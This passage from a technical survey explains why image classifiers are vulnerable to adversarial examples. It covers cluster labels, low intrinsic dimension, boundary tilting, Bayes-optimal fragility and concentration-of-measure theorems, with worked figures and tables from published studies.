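If the averaging network is fragile because it ignores the differences between clusters, labels that name the clusters might help, and Li and colleagues proved that they do. They trained a network to identify which of the k clusters an example came from. The softmax function turns the network's k scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for the original two-class problem is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones.

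Under the same data assumptions, each neuron's weights now line up with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier is robust to changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor. These neurons have no biases to keep them inactive, but the softmax has a similar effect because exponentiation makes the largest score dominate the sum, so small increases in many other scores hardly matter. If the scores are large and we ignore the noise, the attacker has to move an example halfway to another centre, a distance of 39.2 in 3,072 dimensions.

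The proof guarantees a much smaller distance, √d/10, or 5.5. By the rough calculation above, the averaging network withstands perturbations of size 17.5 with ten clusters, so the guarantee does not show that cluster labels help in this case. The theorems establish how robustness changes as the number of clusters grows, so evidence for any particular number has to come from direct calculation or experiments.

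Cluster labels don't guarantee a robust network, however. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the weights for each cluster are its own centre plus the sum of all the centres of its class. Apart from noise, an example then scores 2d for its own cluster, d for the other clusters of its class and 0 for the rest. The network identifies the cluster of almost every example correctly and has almost no loss, but it responds to all the centres at once. With 100 clusters, a change of about 11 is enough to make it misclassify an example. Gradient training happens to avoid this solution, so the same implicit bias that produces a fragile network with two labels produces a robust one with k labels.

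### Tests on digits and photographs

Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard deep network, in two ways for the same two-class task. For MNIST the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and for CIFAR-10 it was to tell the first five classes from the other five. One network learned only the two merged labels, while the other learned the ten original labels, and the researchers then combined its scores into a two-class answer. In both cases the attacker tried to change the two-class answer. The networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets, against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Training on ten labels also gave better results than training on two in experiments with synthetic clusters.

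In these experiments, Li and colleagues added and subtracted the ten raw scores without the softmax that their theorem uses, which should weaken the effect. If each of ten clusters had a neuron aligned exactly with its centre and no bias, an attacker could fool the classifier that uses summed scores with a change of 22.6, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network and nearly 39.2 with the softmax. The synthetic tests may therefore understate how much training with cluster labels can improve robustness.

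They also looked for averaging in the weights. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the new part. With two labels, each neuron's weights matched all five centres of its merged class about equally, whereas with ten labels they matched mainly one centre. This matches the theory, but the earlier training had probably already sorted the network's representations into ten groups.

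A similar experiment with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also found averaging. CLIP's representations of CIFAR-10 images form roughly perpendicular clusters, even without training on the ten labels.

Both experiments use a shallow classifier whose input is a deep network's representations. They don't show how much the pixels must change to shift those representations, or whether averaging caused the difference in robustness between the ResNet18s trained on images. Ten labels also carry more information than two, which could improve robustness in some other way. Li and colleagues point out that Sitawarin and colleagues had already made object classifiers more robust by training them to recognise the parts of objects, another form of detailed labelling.

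Adversarial training can also counteract averaging. On the synthetic clusters, it worked best with an ℓ2 budget of 40 and moved the weights partway towards separate centres. The resulting network was much more robust than one trained normally on two labels, but slightly less robust than one trained on the ten cluster labels without attacks.

### Finer labels and more classes

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs labelled both by 100 kinds of object and by 20 superclasses of five kinds each. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regression, a linear model, on both sets of labels and on CIFAR-10, and computed the exact distance from each image to the nearest boundary.

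| Labels | Number of classes | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, original classes | 100 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, superclasses | 20 | 0.06 |

The last two rows use the same images, but the model with fewer classes has its boundaries closer to them. This is surprising, because merging the 100-class model's predictions into the 20 superclasses would remove the boundaries within each superclass and add no new ones. No image would get closer to a boundary, so the median distance would be at least 0.10. The model trained directly on the superclasses has a median distance of 0.06.

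The cluster model accounts for this. A linear model has to use one weight vector for all five classes in a superclass, while the 100-class model has a separate vector for each. For 100 perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, grouping them in fives would reduce the largest possible margin of a linear model from 39.2 to 17.5, a factor of 2.2. The measured factor is about 1.7, but photographs are not perpendicular clusters of pixels, so the two factors need not agree closely. The distances also don't measure the models' accuracy, and a less accurate linear model can have boundaries farther from the images.

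Other results seem to suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained networks on a growing number of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked only the images that each network classified correctly. The share still classified correctly after the attack tended to fall as they added classes, though with some fluctuation. They attribute the decline to more complicated decision boundaries.

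Adversarially trained models show a similar difference between datasets. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested three training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 58.0% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10 and 31.5% to 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Lower ordinary accuracy explains only part of the gap. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, 68% to 76% were still classified correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% to 58% on CIFAR-100.

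Wang argues that the usual final layer is partly responsible. It scores an image by comparing its representation with one reference vector per class, and with many classes the representation is nearly perpendicular to almost all of these vectors. A small change can then alter many scores by a large proportion. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and the images are different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

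These findings don't contradict the benefit of finer labels, because the experiments changed different things.

| Comparison | Same images? | What the attacker has to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels or two in training (Li and colleagues) | Yes | The two-class answer in both cases | Finer labels are more robust |
| CIFAR-100 classes or superclasses (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes | The class or the superclass | Finer labels put boundaries farther away |
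| Adding classes (Sun and colleagues) | No | The answer, among more and more classes | More classes are less robust |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (Nanda and colleagues, Wang) | No | The answer, among 10 or 100 classes | More classes are less robust |

Splitting a class into finer labels gives training more information about existing images, whereas adding a class brings in new images. For each old image, the nearest image of another class then either stays at the same distance or gets closer. The attacker also has more wrong classes to target. If the added classes are perpendicular clusters with one mode each, the distance stays the same, so a larger number of classes need not reduce robustness by itself. In photographs, a new class may be much more similar to an old one. For example, adding dogs to a dataset of cats and lorries narrows the wide gap between classes.

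Finer labels could still reduce robustness if the attacker only has to change the fine label. A network that distinguishes dog breeds has boundaries between similar animals, and an attacker may easily cross one of these without making the network mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers testing whether finer training labels improve robustness therefore have to keep both the images and the attacker's goal fixed, as Li and colleagues did.

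The effect of the data on vulnerability can also vary within a dataset. Nanda and colleagues trained several networks to estimate age groups from photographs of faces. Every network was more robust than average on children up to 15 and less robust than average on people aged 40 to 60, which suggests that properties of these images affect robustness regardless of the network. For people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, some networks were more robust than average and others less, so the choice of network also mattered.

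## Directions in which the data barely vary

Two classes can be far apart and still have a decision boundary very close to every example. This happens when a classifier responds to directions in which the examples hardly differ. This barely reduces its accuracy, because ordinary inputs hardly vary along these directions, but an attacker can push an input along them.

### Sheets of data

Suppose all the examples lie on a flat sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point in the room takes three numbers, but locating one on the sheet takes only two. The intrinsic dimension of the data is therefore 2, the ambient dimension is 3, and the codimension, the difference between them, is 1. A curled sheet also has an intrinsic dimension of 2, since an ant on it can still move in only two independent directions. Mathematicians call a smooth sheet of any dimension, flat or curved, a manifold.

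Most of the variance in image datasets lies in a linear subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that the best-fitting subspace needs 98 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 86 to capture the same share for MNIST.

Methods that allow for curvature give lower figures. One of them compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional sheet, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^k, so the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/k). This is 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.02 for k = 30. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used this method in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 15 for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10.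 Two other methods gave 13 and 38 for MNIST, and 28 and 9 for CIFAR-10. These estimates are rough, but the estimated codimension is above 700 for MNIST and above 3,000 for CIFAR-10 in every case.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier is vulnerable when its boundary crosses the sheet of data at a shallow angle and so stays close to it. A two-dimensional example shows how little this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.001 vertically. The label depends on whether the horizontal coordinate x is positive, so a vertical boundary through the origin makes no errors.

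Now tilt this boundary by an angle θ. The signed distance of a point (x, z) from it becomes x cos θ + z sin θ, so the point (1, 0) is at distance cos θ. The share of examples whose label changes is

(1/π) · arctan(0.001 · tan θ).

| Tilt θ | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Share of labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.06% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1.8% |
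| 89.9° | 0.0017 | 17% |

A tilt of 80° shortens the distance by five sixths but changes only one label in 500. Errors become common only when the distance gets close to 0.001, the vertical spread of the data. If that spread were zero, as in the earlier example of data on a horizontal line, no tilt below 90° would change any label.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a linear classifier from the line between the class means. At zero tilt, the classifier assigns each input to the nearer mean. They attribute large tilts to overfitting and demonstrate this with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random static, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half, and an attacker could fool it only by turning the right half grey, which a person would notice.

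They then replaced 5% of the images with pure static, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5%. With regularisation, which here lets the SVM misclassify some training images in exchange for a wider margin on the rest, the tilt was only 3°. Without it, the SVM fitted every training label, including those of the static images, and the tilt was 87°. At that angle, a boundary midway between the class means is a twentieth as far from them as it would be without a tilt. The changes that fooled the unregularised SVM looked like faint noise, as attacks on deep networks do.

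On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the SVM's regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at a moderate tilt. The weakly regularised SVMs relied on directions in which the digits vary little, but never on directions in which they don't vary at all, because those can't help fit the training labels.

Preprocessing can make the problem much worse. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which greatly magnifies the directions in which the digits barely differ. A linear SVM trained on whitened digits had a test error of 1.5%, but input changes of length about 10⁻¹⁸ altered its answers because it depended on variance caused by rounding errors.

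Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks are vulnerable because of a curved version of the same overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers.

### Balls around the training examples

Adversarial training covers only a ball of radius ε around each training example. An attacker can start from any point on the sheet, so a robust classifier has to be right in the sheet's whole neighbourhood, meaning everywhere within ε of it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that the balls can cover the sheet completely but almost none of its neighbourhood. For n training examples on a k-dimensional manifold of volume V in d dimensions, the balls cover at most a share

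[π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · nε^k / V

of the neighbourhood. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ε must be small enough that the neighbourhood does not run into itself.

For a two-dimensional sheet, the bound simplifies to 2πnε²/(dV). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks on two parallel squares, one for each class, with sides of 20 and a distance of 2 between them. They placed 450 training points on a grid so that balls of radius 1 around them cover both squares. These balls cover at most 3.5% of the neighbourhood in 100 dimensions and at most 0.7% in 500. The coverage is so low because, when the codimension is high, nearly all of the neighbourhood's volume is almost ε away from the sheet, and a ball of radius ε reaches that far only directly above its centre.

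A classifier such as the nearest-neighbour rule can still be right outside the balls. Moving an input perpendicular to a flat sheet adds the same amount to its squared distance from every example on that sheet, so its nearest example on that sheet stays the same. The rule fails only when an example from the other sheet becomes closer.

For two parallel sheets a distance of 2 apart, the nearest-neighbour rule withstands every change of size up to ε if each point on a sheet has a training example within 2√(1 − ε). A method that is correct only within distance 1 of a training example needs one within √(1 − ε²) of each point. For ε = 0.5, these distances are 1.41 and 0.87. On k-dimensional sheets, the second method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule, which is at least about 1,000 times as many for k = 20.

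Neither requirement depends on the codimension, because balls of radius 1 are larger than the changes the classifier has to withstand. So in theory, adversarial training can avoid the problem by training on larger perturbations than the attacker can make.

In the experiments, networks trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew. A denser grid of 1,682 points puts a training example within 0.5 of every point on the squares. A network that was right throughout the balls of radius 1 around these examples would therefore withstand every change up to 0.87 in any codimension. The extra points helped, but mainly when the codimension was low. Even with 6,498 points, the networks were less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450 points. This suggests that the networks misclassified points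 inside the balls as well as between them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension. Robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew. In codimensions of 10, 100 and 500, between 93% and 97% of the attacks pointed within 10° of a perpendicular to the circle. But the direct route from one circle to the other is also perpendicular to both, and in codimension 1, where this is the only perpendicular direction, the figure was already 88%. The angles therefore don't show that the attacks used the empty dimensions.

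The nearest-neighbour rule correctly labelled almost all the adversarial examples made against these networks, but this was an easy test because the attacks were not aimed at that rule. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule fooled it but did not fool an adversarially trained network. Some of the altered digits had started to look like digits of the other class.

### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

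If the classes are well separated, a robust classifier can exist even when the codimension is high. But Richardson and Weiss proved that the Bayes-optimal classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples if one class varies much less than the other in some direction.

Suppose class A is a Gaussian cloud centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. Class B is centred at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A vertical boundary halfway between them is 5 from each centre and misclassifies fewer than one example in three million.

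The Bayes-optimal classifier also uses the vertical coordinate z. Examples of A are almost never more than a few hundredths from the horizontal axis, so a point at a greater height is more likely to belong to B, even if it is directly above A's centre. At the point (0, z), class A is more likely than B only if

½z²(1/0.01² − 1) < ½ · 10² + ln(1/0.01),

which means that z must be between −0.10 and 0.10. The boundary is therefore about fifty times closer to A's centre than the vertical line is. If both classes had the same vertical spread, z would drop out of the comparison and the vertical line would be optimal.

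Richardson and Weiss proved general versions of both cases. If one class's spread in some direction shrinks towards zero while the other class keeps some spread in every direction, almost every example of the first class ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. In the robust case, the classes are made of flat sheets, all with the same spread along them and the same small noise around them. As the noise shrinks, the Bayes-optimal classifier approaches assigning each input to the class of the nearest sheet, so it is robust to perturbations of up to half the gap between the classes, in any number of dimensions.

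Unequal spreads make the most accurate classifier fragile, but a robust one may be almost as accurate. In the example, the vertical line is fifty times as far from A's centre as the most accurate boundary, and it adds less than one error in three million. Data like these would explain a network's vulnerability only if training achieved such tiny gains in accuracy.

### Faces with a known best classifier

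Richardson and Weiss compared SVMs with convolutional networks on synthetic images. To make these images, they modelled each class of real images as a collection of flat Gaussian sheets and drew new images from the model. Each sheet had ten dimensions for faces and six for digits. They created twelve two-class tasks with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and three with digits.

In the symmetric version of each task, every sheet had the same slight noise. In the asymmetric version, each class also had a much broader cluster of noisy images. For telling male from female faces, an average ℓ2 change of 0.9 fooled the optimal classifier in the asymmetric version, compared with 3.3 in the symmetric one.

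They then trained several classifiers on the symmetric images, for which they knew a robust classifier with about 100% accuracy existed. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier in five of the tasks.

| Task | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | Gaussian-kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
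| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks were at least 98% accurate in all fifteen tasks but always less robust than the optimal classifier, especially on faces. Wider and deeper networks were no better. Training on up to a million images did not help either, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was considerably less accurate.

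This is strong evidence that training can cause adversarial vulnerability, since the data allowed a classifier that was both accurate and robust. The Gaussian-kernel SVMs came much closer to that classifier but didn't match it either. Their accuracy on the face tasks ranged from 86% to 100%.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real photographs. Networks trained on the symmetric faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real ones, so the synthetic images preserve most of the information needed to classify real faces. But real photographs may have unequal spreads and faint patterns that help to predict the class, and the symmetric design removes both. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the Gaussian-kernel SVMs were more robust than the convolutional networks but on average 7 points less accurate.

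### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues identified one way training can leave a network vulnerable in directions in which the data don't vary. They studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples all lie in a linear subspace. Each training step adds multiples of the examples to a neuron's weights, so it can change the weights only within the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. Its dot product with ordinary inputs is zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers to them, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an input out of the subspace.

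If ℓ of the d dimensions are empty and k of the m neurons are active on an input, the network's score has a gradient perpendicular to the data of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with high probability. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are empty, this is 0.47, however large d is. Typical inputs get longer as √d, while training effectively stops before the lowest scores grow very large. The change needed to flip the answer on the lowest-scoring examples can therefore become a tiny fraction of their length.

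A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues also proved that adversarial examples exist, and that a single direction works for every input. But their proof applies only when the dimensions in which the data do not vary far outnumber the neurons. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this limits it to networks of at most about eight neurons.

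Two simple remedies are to start with smaller weights and to penalise large ones. The penalty multiplies the unused part by a number slightly below 1 at every step. If that number is 0.9999, only 0.7% remains after 50,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on them with smaller initial weights. This made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the 32 dimensions, but hardly any more robust to attacks within those dimensions. Since the data stayed the same, the extra vulnerability in the perpendicular directions came from training.

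Haldar and colleagues object that these leftover weights matter only because training stops early. With longer training, the other weights would keep growing until the leftover ones were negligible by comparison. Haldar and colleagues propose a cause of vulnerability that longer training does not remove. In their model, each cluster is slightly displaced from the shared subspace in its own random direction. The displacement helps identify the cluster, so the network learns to respond to it.

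Suppose there are k clusters with an intrinsic dimension of d, the codimension is g, and the displacement has a standard deviation of τ in each dimension. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, an attacker can fool the network with a perpendicular ℓ2 change of order

d / (τ√(kg)).

If the total length of the displacement, roughly τ√g, stays fixed as the codimension grows, the ℓ2 change needed levels off, while the ℓ∞ change needed shrinks towards zero because the attacker can spread the same length over more dimensions. In the limit, the perpendicular route is no shorter in ℓ2 than the route between cluster centres that Frei and colleagues had already found. In this model, a high codimension therefore adds little to the ℓ2 vulnerability that the clusters cause by themselves.

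To test the effect of codimension, Haldar and colleagues added plain grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders contain no information and leave all distances between images unchanged, so a classifier that ignores them is as robust as before. But networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. For ℓ2 attacks, this effect levelled off as the borders grew. Again, robust classifiers existed, but training did not produce them.

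Directions perpendicular to the sheet of images cannot account for every adversarial example. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) splits attacks on image classifiers into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the sheet, but attacks confined to it also succeed. The confined attacks often made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character. Some of these changes may bring an input close to another class in a way a person would recognise, which is a different problem from sensitivity to faint noise.

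### The regions networks assign to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions that networks assign to each class instead of the classes themselves. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images,

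(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio equals the number of directions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one of them is above zero.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with such a high ratio fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Most of the generated images looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest ratios.

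However, the participation ratio does not measure the intrinsic dimension of the region where a network's confidence exceeds 90%. That region has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The search also starts from static, so if the region is close by, the search ends almost where it began and the resulting images are as varied as the static. A high ratio may therefore result from a nearby boundary rather than cause it.

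Salvatore and colleagues also modelled the regions as ellipsoids of different dimensions. As the dimension rose to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50. Even 50 is far more than an adversarial attack needs, since changing every pixel by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a squared length of only 3.

The robust accuracy of the 18 networks ranged from zero to over 70% on the same ten classes of photographs, so the codimension of the data cannot explain these differences.

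## How a class fills the input space

Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable if the data spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to have almost all their mass near any set of non-negligible probability. Photographs fill only a small part of their input space, so it is unclear whether the theorems apply to them.

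### Concentration of measure

Suppose points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so the average square of each coordinate is 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 0.58 in 3 dimensions but only 0.045 in 500. This means that in 500 dimensions nearly all the points are close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the north pole.

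In high dimensions, a region of a sphere grows very fast as it takes in nearby points. A hemisphere of a unit sphere, extended to include every point within 0.1 of it along the surface, covers 55% of the sphere in 3 dimensions. It covers 84% in 100 dimensions, 98.7% in 500, and all but about two parts in 100 million in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Small regions also grow fast in high dimensions. In 500 dimensions, a polar cap with 1% of a sphere's surface reaches almost to the equator. If we enlarge it by 0.10, it covers half the sphere, and if we enlarge it by 0.21, it covers 99%. In 3 dimensions, a 1% cap would have to grow by 1.37 to cover half.

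A cap is the slowest-growing shape. By the isoperimetric inequality, every other region with the same share of the sphere covers at least as much after the same enlargement. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to bound the growth of any region with at least half the sphere. Enlarged by ε, it covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The concentration function describes this growth for any distribution. Write μ(E) for the probability of a region E, and E_ε for the region together with every point within ε of it. Then

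h(α, ε) = the smallest possible μ(E_ε) among all regions E with μ(E) ≥ α.

In 500 dimensions, for example, the sphere has h(0.01, 0.21) = 0.99.

To apply this to a classifier, let E be the set of inputs it misclassifies. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on every input in E_ε, so a classifier with error rate α has an error rate of at least h(α, ε) under attack. Here an attack succeeds only if the classifier's output differs from the changed input's own true label, so the argument does not cover perfect classifiers.

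### Concentric spheres

Bubeck and colleagues discuss experiments on concentric spheres from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3. The boundary halfway between the spheres is therefore 0.15 from every example.

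Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it by moving each point along its own sphere, which never changes the true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

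They proved that any model with an error rate of α on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. The best case is a classifier that collects all its errors in one polar cap. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, which gives 0.10.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
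|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.21 |
| One in ten million | 0.23 |

To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well for its error rate as a far simpler one. On this data, a trained network could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

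The simpler network shows how so few errors can lie so close to every input. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were in this range. After training on one million, at least 325 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹.

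On a random point, weights that are too large cancel out those that are too small, but an attacker can shift the point's length onto the coordinates with the worst weights. For instance, a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along a coordinate with a weight of 1.1 scores 1.1 and gets the wrong label.

Gilmer and colleagues started this network from perfect weights and trained it further. The average loss on new points fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Ordinary training lowers the average loss even if that moves some weights out of the safe range.

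In this task, a robust classifier is possible for the distribution and the family of networks contains one, but training finds it only under favourable conditions. The theorem explains why the remaining errors are close to almost every input, though not why any errors remain.

### When adversarial examples are inevitable

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every concentrated distribution. Suppose any region with at least half the probability contains more than 1 − α of the probability once it is expanded by a distance b. Then an attacker who can move each input by up to b can cause errors on more than half the inputs of any classifier whose error rate is α.

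Enlarging the error region E, which has probability α, by b makes it cover more than half the distribution. Suppose it covered at most half. The region outside the enlarged E would then have probability at least half, so by assumption it would cover more than 1 − α after being enlarged by b, and would overlap E. Some point outside the enlarged E would therefore be within b of E, which is a contradiction because the enlarged E contains all such points. Since the enlarged E covers more than half the distribution, enlarging it further makes it cover nearly everything.

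For example, suppose the data has n independent features and an attacker may replace up to b of them. If a region has probability α, the inputs within b replacements of it have a total probability of at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/α. With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, an attacker who may change about 300 features, or 3% of them, can cause errors on 99% of inputs. The features need not have the same distribution, but they must be independent, so the bound does not apply directly to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

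Shafahi and colleagues replaced independence with a limit on density. They considered images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which form a cube of volume 1. Let U be the highest density a class reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to pure static, which has density 1 everywhere. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of examples that are misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another answer is at least

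1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class consists of random static, so that U = 1, a change of length 1 is enough to change the classifier's answer for 99.97% of its examples. This change is tiny compared with the distance between two random static images, which is about 23 in 3,072 dimensions. Unlike the theorems about error regions, this theorem also applies to classifiers that are perfect on ordinary inputs, because the attacker only has to reach a point with a different answer, and that point may be a meaningless image.

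The guarantee disappears quickly as U grows. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 uses an ℓ2 budget of 1.74. At this budget, the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 2 billion. A class reaches that density if 31 of the 3,072 values in its images each stay within half their range and the rest are uniform random noise. Photographs are far more restricted than this. If they lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite.

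Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They suggest adding a little noise to every pixel, which gives the sheet some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U finite, but a thin layer around a sheet has an enormous density, so the theorem may still guarantee nothing. They conclude that nobody can know the exact limits for real images. The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks on the cube, where the formula is the same but only budgets below 1 make sense.

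Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the problem of density by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator takes a list of d random numbers from a bell curve, the latent vector, and turns it into an image. Smooth means that a small change to the latent vector changes the image only a little. If a latent change of length t never changes the image by more than Lt, and no class covers more than half the images, then a change of length η can alter the answer on at least

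1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

of all images. For η = 2L this is 83%. Suppose that L is 1 and that images are on average as long as their latent vectors, about √d. Then the change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000. The bound holds even if the altered image must itself be one that the generator can produce.

The theorem places no condition on the classifier, so it also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very large d can't describe natural images. They see no contradiction at d = 100, the value they used, because the limit is still large enough.

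A continuous generator also leaves no gap between classes. The latent vectors form one connected space, so the images do too, and the generator must produce some images on the border between the 3s and the 8s. In high dimensions, concentration of measure puts most images near such a border. The image samples suggest but do not prove that real classes are r-separated. If they are, no continuous generator of this kind can describe them exactly. The theorem also covers discontinuous generators, but a jump as large as the gap between classes weakens the bound by the same amount.

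| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Classifiers covered | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | Those that make errors | Reaches a misclassified point on the same sphere |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Those with enough errors | Reaches a misclassified point |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density in a cube | All that label the whole cube | Gets an answer other than the original label |
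| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator | All | Changes the answer |

### Localized classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all its mass lies in an exponentially small part of the input space. They call this property "concentration", but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which requires data to be spread out.

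Their theorem is for data in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier has an error of at most δ under ℓ2 attacks with budget ε. Then some class has at least 1 − δ of its mass in a set of volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, each has at least 1 − Kδ of its mass in a similarly small set.

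The proof concerns the inputs of a class that no attack can move out of the class's region. These inputs must be at least ε from the region's edge, so they lie in what remains after we remove an outer layer of thickness ε. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of any shape is close to its edge. Removing this layer from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 leaves a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined shapes, no region of the same or smaller volume keeps a larger share. For ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the remaining share is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

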